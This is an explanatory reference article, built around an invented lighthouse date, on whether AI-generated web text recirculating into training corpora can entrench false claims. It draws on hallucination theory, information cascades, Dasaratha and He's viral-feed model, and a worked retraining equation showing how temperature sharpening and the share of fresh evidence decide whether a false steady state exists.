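# Can re-shared AI-generated text lock false claims into future training data?

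## How web text becomes training data, and what lock-in would mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous collections of text, and the public web is the largest source of that text. Since late 2022, such models have also written a good part of the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that in August 2026 about 24 percent of the pages a crawler can reach contained text that AI had generated or edited. One model's mistake can therefore appear in the text a later model learns from. It is a separate and harder question whether the mistake can stay there and crowd out the truth while new evidence for the truth keeps arriving.

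### Models, corpora, crawls and retrieval

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by repeatedly picking a token based on those probabilities. The probabilities come from pretraining, the first stage of learning, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights, billions of internal numbers, so that the model gives high probability to the text in its training corpus, the body of text it learns from at this stage. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese online retailer JD.com, reports a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a much smaller training run, open to outside audit, with a corpus of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80 percent of them from web data.

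Web text enters a training corpus through a crawler, a program that fetches pages, notes the links on them and fetches the linked pages in turn. The best-known public collection comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages. According to a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study that Common Crawl cites, at least 64 percent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the collection is a sample of the web and seldom includes the whole of any site. Pages close to the well-linked core of the web are more likely to be included, because the crawler gives their addresses priority.

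When a user asks a question, a retrieval system searches a collection of documents, often the live web, and adds the best matches to the model's input. The model then composes an answer from them. Unlike training, this process does not change the model's weights.

### One false date on its way round

In an invented example, keepers first lit the lighthouse at Port Ellery harbour in 1871, and only one web page gives the date. A travel site asks a language model to write about the harbour, and the model writes that the lighthouse dates from 1862.

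*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that pretraining leads to errors of this sort even when every document in the corpus is correct. A model cannot work out a date from a pattern, so it must either memorise the date or guess, and a date that appears only once is hard to memorise. The paper's lower bound ties the error rate to the share of facts that occur exactly once. If 20 percent of the birthdays in a corpus appear once, one should expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The paper argues that later tuning does not fix this, because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", whereas a guess sometimes scores.

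The travel site publishes its page. Two other sites reword it, a hotel copies the date onto its home page, and a forum post about "the 1862 lighthouse" gets votes. Search engines rank the travel page highly because other pages now link to it. None of these people has checked the date, which is understandable because they can all see several pages that agree. The next crawl follows the new links and collects a handful of pages that give 1862 and, if the crawler happens to reach it, the one page that gives 1871.

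Developers then filter the pages. JD.com's pipeline, for example, removes menus and advertisements, keeps one copy from each set of near-identical pages (deduplication), and scores the rest for quality. Deduplication may remove a page that repeats another almost word for word, but it keeps the reworded articles because they count as different documents. The company's scoring models rate factual accuracy, among other things, but a model that was never trained on the right date has little basis for identifying a wrong one. JD.com also uses a model to rewrite good web passages in other styles while preserving their meaning, which would presumably preserve a wrong date as well as a right one.

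The next model learns from a corpus in which 1862 appears repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues observe that large models rarely make mistakes about facts that many documents mention, such as Einstein's birthday. For the same reason, models should also learn a falsehood that many documents repeat. When someone asks the new model about Port Ellery, it answers 1862 more reliably than its predecessor did, and someone publishes the answer.

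*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) separates two forces in loops of this kind. Drift is the random change that occurs because each generation of text is a finite sample from the last. In Riis's mathematical model, which replaces the neural network with a simple counter of word sequences, drift leaves the expected frequency of a word unchanged from one round to the next. But a word with frequency *p* is missing from a batch of *M* words with probability (1 − *p*)^*M*, so the rarest words are the most likely to disappear. Selection is whatever makes some text more visible or durable than other text, including publication, ranking, verification and omission. With drift alone, a date on one obscure page would probably vanish, whether it was 1871 or 1862. In the Port Ellery story, the false date gained an advantage over the true one because people and search engines favoured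 the pages that carried it. Researchers use the term curation when people, ranking systems or filters select some generated items over others before training.

### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in means that a false claim stays dominant across rounds of training even though new independent evidence keeps arriving and favours the truth. For Port Ellery, it would mean that successive models give 1862 more often than 1871 while most of the new independent evidence supports 1871. A round is one cycle from a model's output through publication and crawling to the next model. Independent evidence is text not derived from earlier model output, such as a newly scanned harbour ledger or an article by a historian who has examined the plaque in person. This definition follows the pattern that Dasaratha and He (2022), in *Learning from Viral Information*, found in a model of news sharing, where a false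 majority can persist even though most new stories are true.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses "lock-in" more broadly, for any set of ideas, values or beliefs, including moral views, that becomes dominant and persistent. Its formal version also requires the entrenchment to be irreversible. The paper focuses mainly on people and chatbots that learn from each other. A user treats the chatbot's answer as an independent opinion, although it is partly based on what users said before, and so counts the same evidence twice. Similar double-counting can happen when many web pages repeat 1862 from one source.

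The narrower definition differs from that of Qiu and colleagues in two ways that affect what counts as evidence. First, they use a loss of diversity as their observable sign of lock-in, but diversity also falls when people converge on a correct answer, so a fall in diversity alone cannot show that a falsehood has prevailed. Second, they require lock-in to be irreversible, which is too strict. Suppose the Port Ellery tourist office could displace the false date of 1862 with a determined campaign of letters to webmasters, but the ordinary trickle of true reports could not. The false date would still be locked in for as long as nobody mounted the campaign.

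Three other things look like lock-in. The first is the one-off error. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading model three times for a co-author's birthday and got three different wrong dates. If models' errors varied like this, with 1862 in one answer and 1880 in another, no single false date would be repeated often enough to compete with the correct one, 1871, however often the models were wrong.

Training corpora also contain many misconceptions that began with people, and models reproduce some of them. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out". If a Victorian guidebook had misprinted the date as 1862 and writers had copied it for a century, a model that answered 1862 would be reproducing its sources accurately. A thought experiment can distinguish such errors from those caused by the loop. Suppose we removed all model-written text from the corpus, along with everything people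 derived from it, and trained again. If the new model still answered 1862, the error would come from the human sources rather than the loop.

The third is model collapse, the loss of quality or variety in models trained repeatedly on model output. Shumailov, Gal and colleagues (2024) made the term well known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which found that indiscriminate training on generated text makes the tails of the original distribution, its rare and unusual content, disappear. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 earlier papers. Some concern a model's average error on real data, others the shape of the distribution it has learned, and one the rate at which extra data improves it. None of the eight concerns whether a particular claim prevails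 over competing claims.

Model collapse and lock-in can therefore occur separately. A model might write varied, fluent prose and score well on every benchmark but still give the wrong date for one lighthouse, and all its successors might repeat the error. A collapsing model might instead lose the lighthouse altogether and have no date to give. Collapse could still contribute to lock-in if a true but rarely mentioned fact disappears, because a false one could then more easily take its place. But evidence for or against collapse does not settle whether lock-in occurs.

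### A slow route and a fast one

Generated text can come back to a model in two ways. The slower way is through retraining, as in the story above, which takes months at best. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives January 2026 as the end of that model's training data and 9 June 2026 as its release date, a gap of more than four months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. A page or correction published after a model's cutoff can only enter the training data of a later model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one, so an error in an older model's weights can reach it only through text.

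The fast way is through search and retrieval. A chatbot with web access can read the travel site's page an hour after publication and repeat 1862 to the next person who asks, who may then publish it too. Recirculation means the return of generated text as input to later writing, whether or not anyone retrains a model. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, built a small version of this loop by giving published articles to later writers as source material. All the writers were models whose weights never changed. Commercial products already do something similar. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection tool classified about 16 percent of the distinct sources those services cited as AI-generated.

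Companies use separate bots to collect training data and to retrieve pages for answers. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect pages that may go into training, OAI-SearchBot to find pages for its search results, and ChatGPT-User to open a page when needed to answer a user's question. Anthropic divides the same tasks among ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User, respectively. A site owner can block the training crawler and allow the search crawler. A false claim on the site may then reach current answers directly, but future models only through pages on other sites. Even the crawling is not fully separate, because OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes if a site allows both.

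The routes also respond differently to correction. If the travel site changes 1862 to 1871, a retrieval system can pick up the new date the next time it reads the page. A model that absorbed the old date in pretraining keeps it until its developer trains or tunes it again. Strictly, lock-in happens only through the slow route, because it is defined in terms of rounds of training. But the fast route can contribute by repeating a false claim in new words each time, keeping it in circulation until the next crawl.

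### What lock-in would need

For a false claim to lock in by way of generated text, several things have to go wrong together.

1. Generated errors must reach the web. The figure of 24 percent from Visokay and colleagues shows that generated text does so in quantity, but it counts pages with any substantial AI involvement, including human writing that a model merely edited, and a page of that kind may be perfectly accurate.

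2. Selection must favour them. Somebody or something has to give the false version more links, votes, copies or search traffic than the true one. Visokay and colleagues found AI text least common on the web's most central sites, at 11.6 percent of pages, and most common on the least connected, at 27.5 percent, which is not where one would look first for influence.

3. They must survive filtering. Developers know that generated text gets into their corpora. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, list the usual responses as data cleaning, watermarking (hidden statistical marks by which software can recognise generated text) and policies on synthetic data, and add that some developers simply ignore the problem.

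4. Models must learn the errors and amplify them. Learning alone may not be enough. Riis shows that a model which matches its corpus perfectly, and writes by sampling from what it learned, passes each claim on in the proportion in which it found it. If the same model always chose the likeliest continuation, a corpus that said 1862 in 60 percent of cases would yield 1862 every time. This is sharpening, giving the more common answer more often than its share of the evidence. Strong sharpening could in principle make up for weak selection, and the reverse.

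5. Independent correction must be too weak. What counts is the fresh share, the part of each round's new weight that comes from evidence independent of earlier model output. That share can be small because few people write about Port Ellery at all, or because filters throw out the harbour ledger as a badly scanned document, or because twenty rewordings of the travel page outweigh one historian.

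## Why popular false stories can sustain themselves among rational sharers

Lock-in requires a false claim to survive while corrections keep arriving. Economists have described two ways in which people who reason correctly from what they see can settle on a falsehood together, even though a reader who knows that a feed favours popular stories can discount what it shows. In the older account, information cascades, most of the evidence is hidden. In a newer model by Krishna Dasaratha and Kevin He, the evidence stays in circulation but popular falsehoods outweigh it.

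### Information cascades

The older account dates from 1992, when Abhijit Banerjee published one version and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a queue of people who must each adopt or reject something, such as a new medical treatment. At the start, the treatment is as likely to be good as bad. Each person gets one private signal, which is more likely to be right than wrong, and can see what everyone earlier chose but not their signals.

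Ann goes first and follows her hint, so Bob can work out what it was. If Ann adopted and Bob's hint is also favourable, he adopts. If his hint is unfavourable, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. If both adopt, Carol knows that Ann's hint was favourable and that Bob's probably was too. Even if her own hint is unfavourable, the evidence still favours adopting, so she adopts either way. She is in an information cascade, which means her best choice no longer depends on her private information.

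Carol would have adopted whatever her hint was, so Dan can't infer her hint from her choice. He faces the same decision she did and also adopts regardless of his own hint, as does everyone after him, so Ann and Bob in effect decide for the whole queue. When hints are right 55 percent of the time, the queue ends up in the wrong cascade about 43 percent of the time.

Cascades depend on people seeing one another's choices but not their hints. If people could see the hints too, the evidence would accumulate and the queue would eventually reach the right answer. Cascades are also fragile, because however long the queue grows, its behaviour is based on little more than two hints. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that even a small amount of new information can dislodge a cascade, and they use this to explain why fads, including surgical ones, come and go.

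People on a social media platform pass on the evidence itself. A news story stays visible after someone shares it, and new stories keep arriving. By the logic of cascades, users should eventually reach the right conclusions.

### A feed with a known bias

Dasaratha and He showed that popular false stories can sustain themselves even when the users sharing them are rational. They first circulated their paper in August 2022, and the June 2026 version is titled *Learning from Viral Information* (earlier *Learning from Viral Content*). In their model, a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and the platform already holds a few stories when users begin arriving one at a time.

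1. The user finds one original story from an outside source. It supports the truth with probability *q*, which is above one half. The stories are independent of one another.
2. The user sees a feed of *K* stories that were already on the platform.
3. The user endorses *C* of those *K* stories, where *C* is smaller than *K*. Endorsing stands for sharing, reposting or upvoting, and adds one point to a story's popularity.
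4. The user posts the original story, which starts with a popularity of one.

The virality weight, λ, is the probability that the platform fills a slot in the feed by drawing a story in proportion to its popularity, so that a story with twice the points is twice as likely to be drawn. Otherwise, the platform draws uniformly at random from all the stories.

The users are ideal reasoners. They know *q*, *K*, *C* and λ, know how other users behave, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, allowing for the bias in the feed. They benefit only from endorsing true stories. In the main model, they cannot see how popular or how old a story is, or how many users came before them. Nobody lies, and most of the stories that people post are true.

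Dasaratha and He track a single number, viral accuracy (*x*), the share of all popularity held by true stories. Together with λ, it gives the chance that any one story in a feed is true, which they call sampling accuracy:

*p* = λ*x* + (1 − λ)*q*

The second term is the model's source of correction, because random draws are right with probability *q* no matter how inaccurate the popular stories have become.

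### Where new popularity goes

Each user adds *C* + 1 points of popularity, one for the new story and *C* for the endorsements. The inflow accuracy function, φ(*x*), is the share of those points that goes to true stories on average when viral accuracy stands at *x*:

φ(*x*) = (*q* + expected number of true stories endorsed) / (1 + *C*)

The expected number depends on how many true stories the feed contains and on what users do with them. The number of true stories follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *K* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*.

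A simple way to use a feed is the majority rule: endorse stories on whichever side has more of them, and let one's own story break a tie. Take a feed of seven stories, three endorsements, and stories that are right 55 percent of the time. If at least four of the seven are true, the user endorses three true ones. Otherwise the user endorses three false ones. At λ = 1, where *p* equals *x*, this gives

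φ(*x*) = [0.55 + 3 · P(Binomial(7, *x*) ≥ 4)] / 4

| Viral accuracy now | Chance that most of a feed is true | Share of new popularity going to true stories | Viral accuracy tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 14.0% | rise |
| 30% | 12.6% | 23.2% | fall |
| 40% | 29.0% | 35.5% | fall |
| 50% | 50.0% | 51.3% | rise |
| 60% | 71.0% | 67.0% | rise |
| 90% | 99.7% | 88.5% | fall |

New points raise the average when they are more accurate than the existing stock and lower it when they are less accurate. Viral accuracy can therefore settle only where the two are equally accurate, that is, where φ(*x*) = *x*. This example has three such fixed points, at about 0.146, 0.480 and 0.884.

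The middle fixed point, 0.480, is unstable. The inflow pushes viral accuracy up when it is slightly above 0.480 and down when it is slightly below, so even a tiny disturbance grows. At 0.146 and 0.884, the inflow corrects small disturbances. Dasaratha and He prove that viral accuracy always converges to some fixed point of φ, and that it has a positive chance of converging to any fixed point that is stable from at least one side (their Theorem 1). Those fixed points are the steady states. At 0.884, most of the stories people see are true. At 0.146, a misleading steady state, about 85 percent are false, although 55 percent of all stories posted are true.

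The figure of 0.146 comes from the four points each user adds. The user's new story adds 0.55 of a true point on average. The three endorsements together add only about 0.03, because roughly 99 users in 100 see a feed with a false majority and endorse false stories. The total is 0.58 true points out of four. New true reports keep viral accuracy above zero, but three endorsements of popular stories outweigh each report.

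Early luck decides which steady state the platform reaches. After *t* users, the next one moves viral accuracy by only about 1/(*t* + 1) of the gap between the accuracy of that user's points and the current level, so the tenth user can shift it noticeably but the ten-thousandth barely can. If a platform starts with seven stories that are each right 55 percent of the time, there is a 39 percent chance that most are false, which would put viral accuracy below the tipping point of 0.480. Later users may still raise it above that point. Randall Munroe described the same loop in Reddit comments on the company's blog in 2009. A comment with a few early upvotes moves to the top, where more people read it and vote for it.

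Once a platform has built up a lot of popularity, a misleading steady state is much harder to reverse than a cascade. To raise viral accuracy from 0.146 to above 0.480 at once, someone would have to add endorsements of true stories equal to about 64 percent of all the popularity the platform had accumulated. A tourist office might manage that for a little-discussed local lighthouse, but it would take an enormous campaign for a subject that millions of people had already discussed.

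### A threshold in the virality weight

Whether a misleading steady state exists depends on λ. In the same example, with seven stories and three endorsements, the only steady state at λ = 0 has a viral accuracy of about 0.59. Raising λ improves this accuracy, to about 0.72 at λ = 0.5. Showing people popular stories helps here because a random story gives the evidence of one source, while a popular one also reflects the judgement of earlier users who each compared it with several others.

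The improvement continues until λ reaches about 0.76, the critical virality weight, λ\*. The informative steady state has risen to 0.853 by then, but the curve of φ has dropped far enough to touch the line φ(*x*) = *x* at a second point, near 0.309. When λ exceeds λ\*, the curve crosses the line near that point.

Theorem 2 in *Learning from Viral Information* shows that this pattern holds even when users choose their best strategy rather than follow the majority rule out of habit. The theorem describes equilibria, in which no user could do better by acting differently, in the limit as the number of users grows. For any λ above zero and below λ\*, the only equilibrium is the majority rule, and it leads to a single steady state in which viral accuracy exceeds *q*. At λ\*, the majority rule is still the only equilibrium, but a misleading steady state now exists. Above λ\*, every equilibrium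 has at least one misleading steady state. For some settings λ\* does not exist, and then no virality weight produces a misleading steady state.

Expected accuracy drops suddenly at λ\*, because a misleading outcome already has positive probability there. At this threshold, the misleading fixed point is stable only from below, so if viral accuracy rises slightly above 0.309, it drifts up towards the informative state. Random noise could push it over that point, but each user moves the total less than the one before. Dasaratha and He prove that the noise can shrink fast enough that, with positive probability, viral accuracy approaches the fixed point from below and never crosses it.

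To measure the drop, they ran simulations with *q* = 0.55, three endorsements, and feeds of six, eight or ten stories. For each feed size, they tried virality weights above the threshold in steps of 0.02, found an equilibrium at each weight, and simulated it 200,000 times with 150,000 users each time.

| Stories in a feed | Critical virality weight λ\* | Expected viral accuracy just below λ\* | At the first weight tested above λ\* | Chance of a misleading outcome above λ\* | Average belief in the truth in the misleading state |
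|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.88 | 86% | 67% | 32–36% | 36–37% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 86% | 67% | 27–33% | 33–35% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 87% | 70% | 23–30% | 29–35% |

At every weight λ tested above the threshold, the platform settled on a falsehood more than 22 percent of the time. When it did, the average user's belief in the truth after reading their feed was below 38 percent. Raising λ further made the good outcomes slightly more accurate, but far too little to offset the bad ones. Expected accuracy was at most 73 percent above any threshold, compared with at least 86 percent just below.

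A platform might set λ above the threshold λ\* anyway. In their August 2023 version, Dasaratha and He work through a case with feeds of six stories, three endorsements and very weak evidence (*q* = 0.51), where λ\* is about 0.77. Expected viral accuracy is about 76 percent with λ just under the threshold and about 53 percent at λ = 1, because the platform then ends up badly wrong nearly half the time. But users also agree with one another more at λ = 1, whether they are right or wrong, so a company that wanted consensus rather than accuracy would choose that setting.

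### Why users cannot reason their way out

The users know all of this, including the value of λ and that the platform may have settled on a falsehood, but they cannot tell from inside the platform whether it has. A feed full of stories on one side looks much the same whether that side is true or false. The content of the stories gives no clue either, because the two answers were equally likely at the start.

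Users heavily discount what they see once λ passes the threshold. With feeds of six stories and λ just below the threshold, a four-to-two split leaves a user about 95 percent sure that the majority is right. At λ = 0.88, just above it, the same split leaves the user about 61 percent sure, and even a unanimous feed makes the user only 83 percent sure. Close splits become much weaker evidence because they are more typical of a misleading steady state, where feeds are more mixed, than of an informative one.

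But 61 percent is still higher than 55. Suppose a user in the misleading state has found a true story and sees four false stories and two true ones. A user who weighs the two kinds of evidence correctly will be about 56 percent confident in the falsehood and will endorse three false stories. This weak belief is enough, because an endorsement counts the same at 56 percent confidence as at 99.

Dasaratha and He show why users would not keep an agreement to rule out misleading steady states, such as a rule that everyone trusts their own story whenever the feed is nearly balanced. With no misleading steady state, most of the feed would reliably be true, and its majority would be better evidence than any single story. Each user would then do better by breaking the agreement and following the majority, even though keeping it would help later users. Once enough users broke it, the misleading steady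 state would return.

Partial scepticism survives in equilibrium at high virality weights, but it does not reliably prevent misleading steady states. With feeds of ten stories and λ = 1, users who see a six-to-four split ignore the feed and follow their own story. They still end up in a misleading steady state 28 percent of the time, where true stories have only 17 percent of the popularity.

Dasaratha and He's model differs from an information cascade, in which Carol's hint was lost because nobody could infer it from her choice. In their model, every user posts the story they found, and later users can come across it. But the feed shows a true but unpopular story less often than a false and popular one. The misleading state therefore survives a stream of new, mostly true evidence that would quickly break a cascade.

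### Random feeds first, popular ones later

Since the damage comes from early luck, one possible remedy is for the platform to wait until the luck averages out before it favours popular stories. Dasaratha and He consider a platform that sets λ = 0 for an initial period and λ = 1 from then on. In the example with seven stories, the random period moves viral accuracy towards 0.59, above the tipping point of 0.480. When the platform then switches to popular stories, the inflow raises viral accuracy to 0.884.

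Dasaratha and He prove that a long enough random period makes the chance of ending up in a misleading state as small as one likes. The platform also reaches the highest accuracy that any fixed virality weight could sustain under any user rule that treats the two answers alike. It does not need to know which stories are true. Dasaratha and He suggest that a regulator could limit viral content early in the discussion of an issue and relax the limit later.

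This makes early users' feeds less informative than they might be. The remedy also works best for new questions. A platform that had already settled at 0.146 could switch to random feeds as well, but the old popularity would remain. If users kept following the majority, the total number of users would have to grow about fourfold before viral accuracy passed 0.480 and the platform could safely switch back.

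Deliberate manipulation makes timing matter more. In *Learning from Viral Content*, presented at a 2024 conference, Dasaratha and He reported that platforms that show less viral content are robust to attackers, while those that show more may be very sensitive to them. In the 2023 version, some arrivals are bots, each of which adds as much popularity as a normal user, but only to false stories. Below λ\*, a formula gives a level of bot activity too low to create a misleading steady state. In the example with seven stories, that level is about 12 percent of arrivals at λ = 0.5 and 5 percent at λ = 0.7, and it falls to zero at λ\*. Above λ\*, a fixed quantity of false content can make a misleading outcome much more likely if it arrives early and users are unaware of it.

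### Which assumptions carry the result

These theorems and simulations about an idealised platform show that rational people can sustain a popular falsehood, but not how often real people do. How widely the result applies depends on which of its assumptions it needs.

Dasaratha and He note that many of the same forces would appear if users naively took the feed at face value. They chose careful users because those seemed the hardest case. The result also doesn't require users to care only about accuracy, as long as they care about it enough. As evidence that people do care, they cite laboratory experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, in which people preferred to share news from more trustworthy sources.

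Whether a misleading steady state can exist depends heavily on the balance between new evidence and endorsements. Each user contributes one new story and *C* endorsements, so new stories account for 1/(1 + *C*) of new popularity. With seven stories in a feed and *q* = 0.55, a misleading steady state can exist when users endorse two stories each, but not when they endorse only one, whatever the virality weight. More accurate stories can also eliminate the misleading state, but with three endorsements and λ = 1, they must be right more than about 82 percent of the time.

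Selection by popularity must also be strong enough. In a misleading steady state, at most half of what people see can be true. Even if every popular story were false, a fraction (1 − λ)*q* of the feed would still be true because of random draws, so λ must exceed 1 − 1/(2*q*). For *q* = 0.55, this limit is only about 0.09. The 2023 version proves that the threshold gets arbitrarily close to this limit when people read and endorse enough stories. Reading more therefore generally makes a misleading steady state easier to sustain, but an even number of stories is somewhat safer than an odd one because users with a tied feed fall back on their own evidence. This is why the threshold for seven stories, 0.76, is lower than the one for eight.

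Some simplifications probably make the misleading state look more stable than it would be in reality. In the model, endorsements count forever. If old ones stopped counting, each new user would keep some influence, and a long run of true stories could carry the platform past its tipping point. Users also have no reason to abstain, because there is no penalty for endorsing a false story. If there were, a user who was only 56 percent sure might endorse nothing, and the misleading state depends on endorsements from such doubtful users, who are common in it. Dasaratha and He fixed the number of endorsements mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. Finally, users in the model can't check a story or ever find out who was right, which is more realistic for some subjects than others.

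The most important assumption is that when a slight majority of the stories in a user's feed support one side, the user endorses only stories on that side. Suppose users instead endorsed true and false stories in the proportions they saw. At λ = 1 the inflow accuracy would then be (*q* + *Cx*)/(1 + *C*), which equals *x* only when *x* = *q*. The misleading steady state would vanish however many stories people endorsed, and viral accuracy would settle at 55 percent, the accuracy of the original evidence. A false majority therefore lasts only if users sharpen it, endorsing the majority side more often than they see it. Bayesian users do this because each is trying to be right, whereas a language model may or may not, depending on its training and sampling method.

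## What changes when a language model replaces the rational sharer

Dasaratha and He's sharers try to back the right side, whereas training changes a language model's weights to make the text in the corpus more probable, whether or not that text is true. This could make lock-in easier or harder, depending on how the mix of claims in the model's output compares with the mix it learned from. Researchers can measure that difference.

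### The sharing model, part by part

| In the sharing model | In training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A user finds one outside story, which is right with probability *q* | Someone publishes a document based on independent evidence | People find the evidence, not the model, and its supply doesn't rise with the model's output |
| The user sees a feed of *K* stories | The model learns from a training corpus | The corpus holds billions of documents, not a handful |
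| The user endorses *C* stories | The model writes a text and someone publishes it | An endorsement adds a point to an old story, while a generated text is a new document |
| Each story has a popularity score | The corpus repeats each claim some number of times | Rewordings can pass for separate evidence |
| Another user arrives | A developer trains another model | Arrivals are few, and each one writes an enormous amount |
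| The user wants to endorse true stories | Training rewards accurate prediction of text | The reward has no term for truth |

A larger corpus doesn't help users who simply follow the majority. In the earlier example, with feeds of seven stories, three endorsements, *q* = 0.55 and λ = 1, the misleading steady state was at 0.146. If each feed held a million stories instead, practically every user would see a false majority whenever viral accuracy was below one half, and would endorse three false stories. New reports would then be the only source of true stories, contributing a quarter of 0.55, so the misleading steady state would fall only slightly, to 0.1375.

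With this much evidence, a single Bayesian sharer who knew *q* and *C* exactly could detect a false majority. In the million-story example, false stories have about 86 percent of the popularity in the misleading state, and true stories have about 89 percent in the informative state. The sharer could measure the majority's share, find that it was 86 percent rather than 89, and conclude that the majority was wrong. Nobody knows the web's equivalents of *q* and *C* that precisely, and pretraining doesn't make this inference anyway. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus, so an 86 percent majority becomes a probability of roughly 86 percent.

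A model in training resembles the naive users Dasaratha and He mention, who ignore how the platform selected their stories. But naivety alone doesn't produce lock-in, because a naive user may repeat both sides in the proportion they saw them.

On the platform, the ten-thousandth user barely changes the total, but a popular model answers the same question for many people from one set of weights, so its errors are correlated. On a minor subject such as the Port Ellery lighthouse, one release might change most of the new text within months. That makes it easier to fall into a false steady state, and also easier to leave one if the next model happens to be right.

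The nearest counterpart to the rational sharer is the developer. People who assemble a corpus can reason about sources, even though the training objective includes no such reasoning. They can exclude a site, include an encyclopaedia several times, or look for signs of generated text. But they can't look up the date of every lighthouse, and their choices change the mix of claims in the training data, not how the model learns from it.

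### A bare equation for retraining

The following equation is this reference's own illustration and not a published result. Let *x* be the share of text about the Port Ellery lighthouse that gives the true date, 1871, with the rest giving 1862. In each round a fraction *a* of the new text, the fresh share, comes from independent evidence, which is right with probability *q*. A model writes the remainder. If the model learned from text in which the true date had share *x*, it gives the true date in a fraction *f*(*x*) of what it writes. The process can settle where

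*x* = *a* · *q* + (1 − *a*) · *f*(*x*)

A user on the platform who posts one story and endorses three corresponds to *a* = 0.25.

If the model repeats each date as often as it found it, *f*(*x*) = *x* and the equation reduces to *x* = *q* for any *a* above zero, as it did for users who endorsed stories in proportion. The false date cannot lock in, although it may take a long time to fade. If each round's text replaces the previous round's and *q* is 0.55, a true date that starts at 17 percent takes about seven rounds to reach 50 percent when *a* = 0.25 and about two hundred when *a* = 0.01.

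Sharpening changes this. A common cause is temperature, a setting that software applies when it picks each token. At a temperature of 1 the software uses the model's probabilities as they are, and lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them. For an answer that takes one token and has two candidates,

*f*(*x*) = *x*^*s* / (*x*^*s* + (1 − *x*)^*s*), where *s* = 1/temperature

At a temperature of 0.5, *s* is 2, and a model that gives one date a 60 percent probability writes that date 69 percent of the time. The table shows the steady states for *q* = 0.55.

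| Temperature | *s* | Steady states when *a* = 0.25 | Tipping point | A false steady state needs *a* below about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.550 | none | never exists |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.787 | none | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.166 and 0.872 | 0.475 | 0.39 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.141 and 0.886 | 0.490 | 0.53 |
| 0 (always the likelier answer) | unlimited | 0.138 and 0.888 | 0.500 | 0.91 |

The steady states for *s* = 2 are close to those of the seven-story platform, which are 0.146 and 0.884. At 0.166, the lower steady state for *s* = 2, independent evidence contributes 0.1375 to the true date's share. The model contributes only about 0.029 because it now writes 1871 less than 4 percent of the time. When *a* exceeds about 0.39, fresh evidence lifts the true date past the tipping point from any starting position.

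Mild sharpening helps somewhat here, as moderate virality did on the platform. At a temperature of 0.7 and *a* = 0.25, there is no false steady state, and the true date's share rises from 0.55 to 0.79. A false steady state appears when the temperature falls to about 0.67.

If no fresh evidence arrives, *a* = 0 and nothing pulls the corpus toward the truth. If the model also repeats claims in proportion and all old text stays in the corpus, the process is a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball from an urn with two colours, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The early draws determine where the proportions settle. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final proportion is equally likely. If the model sharpens instead, whichever date starts with a majority tends to take over. A false date could end up in the majority in either case, but this would not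 count as lock-in, because no independent evidence arrives.

The evidence may also be bad. If *q* is 0.45 because human writers more often give the wrong date, a proportional model settles at 45 percent, which reflects a human misconception rather than lock-in. Sharpening can still make it worse. With *s* = 2 and *a* = 0.25, the true date's share of the text settles at 0.128 if it starts below the tipping point of 0.525, even though nearly half the independent sources support that date. If it starts above the tipping point, it settles at 0.834, even though most of those sources are wrong.

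The equation leaves out a lot, including the possibility of a third answer, long texts and selection after publication. It is useful for identifying what researchers need to measure, which is the share of fresh evidence and the shape of *f*.

### Whether models sharpen

Training a language model on its own output does not necessarily sharpen its distribution, as Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) prove in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. A training step on a sample *y* moves the weights in the direction that raises log *p*(*y*). The average of this update over exact samples from the model equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because the sum is always one. Random sampling still causes the model to change, but without systematic drift, which corresponds to *f*(*x*) = *x*.

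Ordinary settings break this balance. Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its answers, and repeated this for five rounds. The entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out the model's choices are, fell by 60 percent over four rounds. Most of the fall came from training on each answer twice, and the rest came from top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens before choosing among the others. In a single run that trained on each answer once and sampled from the model's unaltered distribution, the entropy stayed flat.

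The sharpening did not improve the model's accuracy on a separate test, which went from 57.3 to 56.7 percent. Among the fifth of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.0 percent. Outside evidence made the model's answers more spread out instead. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers from the question sets, entropy rose by about 31 percent per round.

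Top-p sampling could sustain a false claim even at a temperature of 1. With top-p at 0.95, the setting Sumit and colleagues used, the model never writes the true date if its probability is 5 percent or less and the false date has all the rest. In the bare equation, a false steady state then exists whenever *a* is below about 0.09, because fresh evidence alone cannot raise the true date's probability above 5 percent.

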